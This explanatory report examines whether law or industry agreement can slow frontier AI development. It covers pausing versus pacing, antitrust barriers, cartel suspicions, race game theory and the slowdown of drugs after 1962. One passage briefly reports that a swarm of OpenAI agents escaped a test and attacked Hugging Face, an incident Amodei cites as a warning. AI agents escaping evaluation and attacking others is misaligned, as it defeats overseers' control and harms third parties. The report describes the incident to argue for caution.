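# Whether regulation can slow AI development, and how developers and companies could be held accountable

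## What does slowing AI development mean, and who is asking for it?

Slowing AI development means that developers of the most capable AI take longer over each advance, whether because of a law, an agreement among companies or a company's own choice. Campaigners have asked for this since 2023. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are fierce rivals, each publicly endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four statements came within nine hours. President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Other people care more about accountability than speed, and want governments and courts to enforce rules against identifiable companies and people soon.

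### Training, and the few companies that do it

The dispute concerns AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. In the first stage, pretraining, software feeds the model huge quantities of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, adjust the weights further by rewarding the model for completing tasks. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model without training anything, so a stolen or published copy is nearly impossible to take back.

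Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), by staff at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, gave the usual reason for tracking it, which is that most researchers considered it a good proxy for how powerful a model is. Lawmakers can therefore set a compute threshold above which a duty or prohibition applies. US state laws define a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, by a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip doing a million billion operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips working together would need about four months.

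Few organisations can buy, house and power chips in those numbers. In the United States, the companies that train frontier models, known as frontier developers, are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Chinese companies trail them. A legal limit on training is conceivable because a regulator would have to deal with only a handful of firms, rather than the hundreds of millions of people who use the finished models.

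### Stopping, pausing, pacing and holding back a release

Slowing AI development may mean any of four things. A stop forbids training more capable models, with no date for resuming. A pause halts some or all frontier training for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing lets training continue but limits how fast capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. A delayed release keeps a finished model from customers while the developer's own staff continue to use it and train its successor.

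Delaying a model's release does not necessarily slow AI development. In the summer of 2026, US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Customers have to wait during such a delay, but the developer still has the model and can use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. The more of the research AI systems do themselves, the less a late release slows development. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems.

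Anthropic used several of these brakes at once in November 2026, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Only the pretraining delay postpones the creation of a more capable model. Anthropic also began an experiment in restricting recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future ones.

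Pausing and pacing are harder to tell apart. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks but continued small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The delay looks much like a short pause, yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *How to pace the US frontier*, by researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing broadly enough to include a pause, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

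People have used the word "pause" to mean different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of a 2023 debate among people who mostly thought AI dangerous, distinguishes between several types. A simple pause would start immediately and last six months. A surgical pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have advanced models to study, and would be shorter than the developers' lead over less careful rivals. A regulatory pause would last until a working regulator existed. David Manheim, who took part in the debate, was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, since many opponents were arguing against something that supporters had not proposed.

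### Rules before harm and liability after it

A law can also hold developers accountable without slowing them. Some rules apply before anyone is harmed. A government may require a test, an audit or a licence, and may act against a company that skips it even if nothing has gone wrong. Liability applies after harm, when an injured person sues and a court orders the company to pay. Liability rules do not limit the speed of development, though a company that expects to pay for accidents may choose to proceed more carefully. According to Mynavi News, Amodei would keep existing civil liability alongside new safety rules, so that a company that followed every rule but failed to take due care would still be liable for the damage.

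Rules that apply before harm occurs do not always slow developers down. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill under which a government centre would license outside auditors, and each frontier developer would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and recommend changes if they were not. That version of the draft did not require the company to follow the recommendations.

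The other distinction is between duties placed on companies and duties placed on individuals. A law might require a company to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights or loss of control of a model, and fine the company if it doesn't. Or it might require a named executive to sign the report and hold that person responsible if it is false. The executive could then lose money, their career or, under criminal law, their liberty, whereas a fine on the company comes out of company funds.

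### The calls for restraint, 2023 to 2026

The first call to attract wide attention came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked AI labs to halt at once, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had advised on the text along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories named or counted by Fortune (2023). (Berkowitz's remark that Musk had joined no earlier industry-wide call for a slowdown is therefore mistaken.)

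Future of Life Institute staff clarified that their proposed pause would apply only to the largest training runs, which "a very small pool of actors" could carry out, and not to AI research in general or products already on the market. They hoped that competing companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that governments would begin tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. They conceded that this would take longer than six months. The organisers of the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

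By the summer of 2026, calls to slow AI development were increasingly coming from the people building it. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In July Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide standards body. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that the body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

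On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacked the means to deliberately slow progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but the option of slowing later, with a third party to support it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic staff supplied 533, nearly half the total, OpenAI staff 330, Google staff 191 and Meta staff 62. They all signed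 as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers to anything. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

One of the July signatories, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned in early September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that people viewed more than 172 million times, by The Week's figure. Days later came the essay that changed the debate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, and gave two reasons. Recursive self-improvement had begun, and since roughly that summer had made progress drastically faster. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked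 the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Amodei took as a warning to the whole industry. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with ongoing and employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices and its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
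2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, including an antitrust waiver, since competition law restricts agreements of this kind among rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, so far as anyone can verify compliance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four ascending levels in his plan, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

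The steps rely partly on voluntary promises, which Amodei did not think were enough. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this passage to attack it.

In 2026 Amodei wanted something close to what he had thought pointless in 2023, and he explained the change by what safety researchers could now do with the time. Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for alignment risks was, he wrote, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if spent on alignment. Advocates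 of a surgical pause made a similar case in 2023. His argument is fair for laboratory work but weaker for institutions, because the Future of Life Institute had also wanted time to build oversight, and that work did not depend on having better models to study. In 2026 Amodei himself signed a statement that the governance tools did not exist.

Dario Amodei's rivals replied the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors examine one another's models before release. Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he added that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting, as quoted in The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis thought the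 direction was right but the details still needed work, and pointed to his own standards body. All three agreed on the direction but favoured different mechanisms, and none gave a figure for how much development should slow.

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law in *Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. According to Mynavi News' summary, the speed limit would make developers wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell short of its abilities.

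### Four positions

| Position | What its holders want | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A legal halt to the most advanced AI | Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make such systems illegal |
| Pace | Continued training at a limited rate, with outside checks | Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis; the July signatories want the tools for it |
| Govern without slowing | Duties such as audits, disclosure or a shut-off switch, with no limit on progress | Backers of the federal audit bill; Senator John Kennedy, who proposed a mandatory "kill switch" |
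| Leave it to the companies | No new government limits; developers restrain themselves if they see fit | President Trump, Vice President JD Vance, House Speaker Mike Johnson, the investor and former Trump official David Sacks |

Some people in the last row object to the state imposing a slower pace, not to the slower pace itself. Vance advised anyone "building Frankenstein" to stop, and Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. The White House has since moved somewhat from that position, at least regarding inspection. Amodei notes that its September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

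Several critics of the companies don't fit neatly into any of the rows. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and thinks regulation can change those incentives. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under the direction of the company currently winning the race.

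## Why can no company or country easily slow down alone?

Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but each leads a company that would fall behind if it slowed alone. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, no company can slow its rivals' work by slowing its own. A developer that stopped could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer, because the others would build the same thing.

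The strongest argument that no slowdown will happen applies this reasoning to companies, governments and international agreements. If the companies try to agree among themselves to slow down, they may break antitrust law. If the US government limits all of them, Chinese developers may overtake them. If the two governments sign an agreement, each may suspect the other of cheating. Development could therefore stay fast even if nobody involved were greedy or reckless and everyone sincerely preferred to slow down.

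### A race in numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same pace, fast or slow, each gets 5. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also risks an accident that would hurt both. Each developer counts that risk as a loss of 3 if one of them races and 4 if both do. The table shows each developer's net result, with A's first.

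| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −2 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and loses 2 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

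Now suppose both developers come to fear an accident twice as much, so that the losses are 6 and 8.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −5, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B races, A should still race, because it loses 3 by racing and 5 by holding back. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the losses were more than four times those in the first table, A should hold back whatever B did.

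A penalty can deter racing just as fear can. In the first table, a fine of more than 1 for racing makes it better to hold back if the rival does too, and a fine of more than 3 makes it better to hold back whatever the rival does. This assumes the racer is certain to pay. If a regulator catches only half of all violations, the fines have to be twice as large.

Verification helps even without a fine. In the stag hunt, it gives each developer a reason to expect the other to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it shortens the time a cheating developer can race alone, because a rival that notices will start racing too. The cheating developer then gets a payoff of 6 briefly and 1 afterward, instead of a lasting 5.

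Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that people too readily assume the prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it alone, 60% if the rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, rushing is the better choice for you, because it is safer and leaves you in charge if humanity survives. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Holding back is then better as long as you value a shared future more than about 56% as much as one you control, assuming extinction has zero value.

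Carlsmith also describes a situation worse than either game, in which a player does not believe in the danger. That player will race whatever the others do and will not want an agreement. In the tables above, such a player would set the losses from an accident at zero. Joint racing and joint restraint would then both be worth 5, so the player would gain nothing from an agreement. The prospects for restraint therefore depend largely on what the real players believe and how much they stand to win.

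### Computing contracts and share listings

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors have bet on speed and will not let AI companies slow down. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of this commits the company for years ahead. Anthropic is also preparing to list its shares, and Karpf mocks it for boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

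A company that buys computing power does not have to use it to train a stronger model, since the same chips can serve customers or run safety experiments. But it needs enough revenue to pay for the chips, and it risks losing that revenue if a rival's model is clearly better. Anthropic was able to put off pretraining for six weeks in November, but a year's delay while OpenAI carried on would put much more revenue at risk.

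Companies also differ in their plans to sell shares. In September, Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for market dominance before listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. However, Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* reports that Altman has said OpenAI will not go public, citing safety concerns.

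Amodei thinks competition can also work in favour of safety. In *Part 2* of his essay, he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies usually became much more interested in that practice. This may well work for publishing a risk report or admitting an evaluator, which a company can do without falling behind its competitors. A company that slows down could fall behind, and Amodei does not rely on example alone to achieve a slowdown.

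### Antitrust law

Competing companies could try to slow down together, but US law restricts what they can agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own doesn't break this rule, but rivals that agree on a pace might, because their agreement would resemble one between carmakers to build fewer cars.

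Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", including conversations about joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

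Coordinating a slowdown carries legal risk, and four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged victims are paying AI subscribers, who would get slower improvements for their money. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly praising the same essay may not amount to one.

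Several officials think the companies need no antitrust waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

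But these reassurances mostly concern sharing information about dangers. The 2014 statement covered information such as the signatures of known attacks, not prices, output or strategic plans. Mondaq's lawyers doubt that it settles whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which are much closer to output and strategy. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether an agreement to slow new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

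A law that set the pace would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies do not make an agreement with one another by obeying the same law. An intermediate option is a presidential working group on AI, which former Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin proposed. It would be modelled on a group for financial markets that lets the government bring competitors together without antitrust concerns.

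### The suspicion of a cartel

Many people suspect the leading companies are using safety to get protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said a request for regulation combined with an antitrust exemption made him very suspicious. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he describes the regulations as barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among members of Congress and smaller technology firms.

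The economic reasoning behind this is sound. A safety rule with a large fixed cost hurts a small company more than a large one, and a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead when it starts. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, known as regulatory capture. The American Conservative also questions whether the outside evaluators are independent. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Another, the nonprofit METR, says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose cofounder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president.

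In The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late*, a Financial Times columnist takes these suspicions seriously but still supports a slowdown. The columnist lists several possible motives, including a wish to escape a ruinously expensive race or to have a "cosy cartel, with captured regulators", but replies that governments rightly regulate banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy, which can also do enormous damage. Banks have surely lobbied for favourable rules, but few people conclude that banks should be unregulated.

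The companies' motives matter a good deal in deciding who should write the rules, though they do not settle whether the danger exists. Gomez of Cohere objects to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing them under an antitrust waiver. That objection is hard to answer, but it is much weaker against a public law with a compute threshold, which would exempt small developers until they trained a frontier model. A challenger that reached the threshold would still face costs that today's leaders did not face while they were growing. Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves.

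### China and the White House

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Speaker Johnson gave the standard objection to a legal slowdown on CNN: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He said in the same interview that it was fine if the companies wanted to slow down themselves (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He also wanted to meet them to work out the right balance, and said that regulation has "got to be done right" (Phifer 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). His immediate position therefore leaves the companies to slow down voluntarily, with no penalty for a rival that refuses, as in the first payoff table, where both developers race.

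Trump objects to slowing AI down because he thinks the winner will gain so much. "Who wins AI wins", he told CBS News that same Sunday, although he allowed that "we can put guardrails". On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) covers his attack on efforts to limit the technology, and Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes his claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". If he is right about that power, only the government's unwillingness prevents it from restraining them.

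Vance was more guarded, telling reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Safak's *Trump warns AI critics serve China, claims US regulatory power*. The administration is still open to some cooperation with Beijing, and Amodei praises the steps it took in September towards a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

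Officials in Beijing reject the American framing but haven't offered to slow down. A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and "malicious competition". The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That description has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants the United States to slow its own developers while restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models.

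Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have modelled such a race. The New Indian Express describes four outcomes, which depend on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but each fear that the other will cheat, as in a stag hunt. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up, which Amodei's export controls are meant to prevent. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China may do more for a joint slowdown than chip controls, although the controls could still protect the American lead if there is no agreement.

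In the model, the greater the winner's advantage, the less room there is for any agreement, which is why slogans about winning matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

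### Whether the racer wins anything

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri accepts that countries compete over AI but argues that a country harms itself by giving up safety rules to win. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions behind it.

One assumption behind the case against slowing down alone is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safeguards to move faster may therefore gain only a few months' advantage. But these figures are dated, and Alberto, writing in September 2026, thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. And if AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors, a short lead might grow instead of disappearing.

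Another assumption is that regulation seriously slows innovation. Abiri disputes this mainly with evidence from environmental law, where a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is decent evidence that audits or disclosure duties would not severely hamper AI developers. It has little bearing on a pause or a speed limit, which are meant to slow development.

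Abiri argues most convincingly against the last assumption, that speed makes a country more secure. In the near term, deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. In the medium term, models without safeguards could help small groups build biological weapons. Later, competitors might deploy systems that they can't control. These harms fall on the country that races as well as its rivals, so they increase the losses in the payoff table and make the game more like a stag hunt. But restraint by one country would not remove them all. A Chinese model that helped someone make a pathogen would endanger Americans no matter how careful American companies were.

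Racing could also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rival states become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI as a severe enough threat, even when the technology they fear turns out to be impossible. They recommend that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A government could try to give that assurance without slowing development.

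### How much time coordination could buy

Carlsmith's essay distinguishes what one developer can do from what one or several governments can do, and this distinction helps identify which of these obstacles coordination could remove.

A developer with a lead can use that lead to work on safety ("burning a lead"). It needs nobody's permission, but it can do this only while the lead lasts. A developer can also leave the race and continue its safety research, but the companies still racing pose the same danger as before. The race argument is therefore right that a single company cannot stop frontier development, though that company's restraint may still have some value.

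Within one country, the argument means only that companies need a common rule. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about this case because governments exist partly to solve coordination problems among private actors. Each company could show a regulator its evidence of safety before taking a dangerous step, and keep competing without revealing its secrets to rivals. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in a similar way without building any itself. Legislation could remove or greatly reduce the obstacles posed by commercial pressure and antitrust law. Opposition from Trump, Vance and Johnson makes such legislation unlikely for now, but that opposition is a political choice that a serious accident could change quickly.

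Slowing down is harder between rival countries, and some of the obstacles limit how long any restraint could last. Governments can monitor chips and data centres much more easily than research into better training methods. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers paused, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power would need a little over three halvings to catch up, or just over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. A pause might slow research into training methods, but AI systems doing that research might speed it up. If the halving time fell to four months, the project with a tenth of the compute would catch up in just over a year.

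A joint inspectorate would also have to decide when development could safely resume. Inspectors might need to see an American developer's most sensitive methods to judge its evidence, and the US government would expect anything the developer showed them to reach China. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research. The evidence is strongest against a halt lasting decades, though it does not prove such a halt impossible. A shorter halt may be possible if governments can verify compliance with limits on compute and respond to cheating.

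As in the stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If American officials announce that China will never cooperate, and race, Chinese officials have less reason to hold back. But trusting a rival that then races is the worst outcome in the second table, so an agreement needs inspection as well as goodwill.

Even a workable slowdown has drawbacks, because it delays advanced AI that might cure deadly diseases and reduce other threats to civilisation, such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death at about 0.75% for a person now alive and the yearly risk of a non-AI existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, he estimates that a further year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects the first few years of delay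 to easily meet that threshold. He worries more that enforcing a worldwide limit would concentrate power in one government or project, or that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian states. Those dangers could outweigh the benefit of a particular slowdown even if the risk from AI remained high.

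## Has regulation slowed other technologies?

Carlsmith thinks a coalition of governments could hold back the most dangerous AI systems for a few years. Regulation has probably slowed some profitable technologies, although many people believe such technologies advance whatever the law says, and so doubt that even this delay is possible. New drugs and nuclear plants both arrived more slowly in the United States after the government tightened its rules, and the rules probably caused a good part of the slowdown. But the US government spent much of the 1990s trying and failing to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Frontier AI resembles the slowed industries in some respects and encryption in others.

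### Valuable technologies that few people pursued

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that restraint in developing technology is common. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that she guesses would have substantial economic value but that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed. They include fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Genetically modifying people might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country has pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

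Grace also thinks people overestimate how strongly economic forces drive technology. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She also suspects that people who work on AI risk treat any temporary delay as worthless.

The list refutes the claim that profitable technologies always advance at full speed. It doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because Grace went looking for examples of it, and some of the technologies may have been less valuable than they seem. She allows that biological and chemical weapons, for example, may not be useful. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held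 off because of harms that would fall on others. Nuclear power is a doubtful case by this test, since electricity companies also had selfish reasons to stop ordering reactors.

### What would have happened without the rule

To measure how much a rule slowed a technology, researchers need to know how the technology would have developed without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. If output falls after a law passes, the law may be the cause, but output may also have fallen because the easy discoveries had run out or customers had lost interest.

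An event that prompts a law can slow an industry even without the law. The sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies around 1960, and the scandal led to stricter US drug laws. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, quotes Stanley Lebergott, who told a Senate hearing in 1973 that companies and doctors would have become warier of new drugs even if the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

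Researchers can better estimate what would have happened without a rule by looking at a similar country or market that did not have it. They can also check whether the decline began before the rule did, and whether it was steeper where officials were stricter. The drug studies come closest to doing this well.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a US company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the agency did not object within a fixed time. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of that year also required evidence that the drug worked. They removed the time limit and gave the FDA power over companies' plans for testing drugs on people.

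Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug whose formula nobody has marketed before. Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced after that without the 1962 drug amendments. He estimated about 41 a year, and attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

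This estimate depends heavily on the model, which Peltzman fitted to only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. In the model, market conditions account for that drop, and it predicts a recovery that never came. More than half of the 25 missing drugs therefore come from this predicted recovery, not from a fall below the level just before the law.

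Five years later, Grabowski and his coauthors objected instead that Peltzman's model left out anything that made drugs harder to discover, such as a shortage of good research opportunities, and so attributed to regulation every decline it could not otherwise explain. They used Britain as a comparison, where companies had access to the same science and had lived through the same scandal but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971.

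Grabowski and colleagues measured how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this figure fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British decline would have happened in America anyway, the American rules would account for the remaining factor of about 2.1. Using fuller statistical models, they estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was over a third of the total increase.

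Britain is an imperfect control. The British data covered only two years before 1962. Britain also introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and the American law probably raised British companies' costs too, because they developed drugs for the American market. Both of these effects would make the estimate too low. Later evidence supports the finding. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy, its research productivity fell by 58%, while America's fell by 26%.

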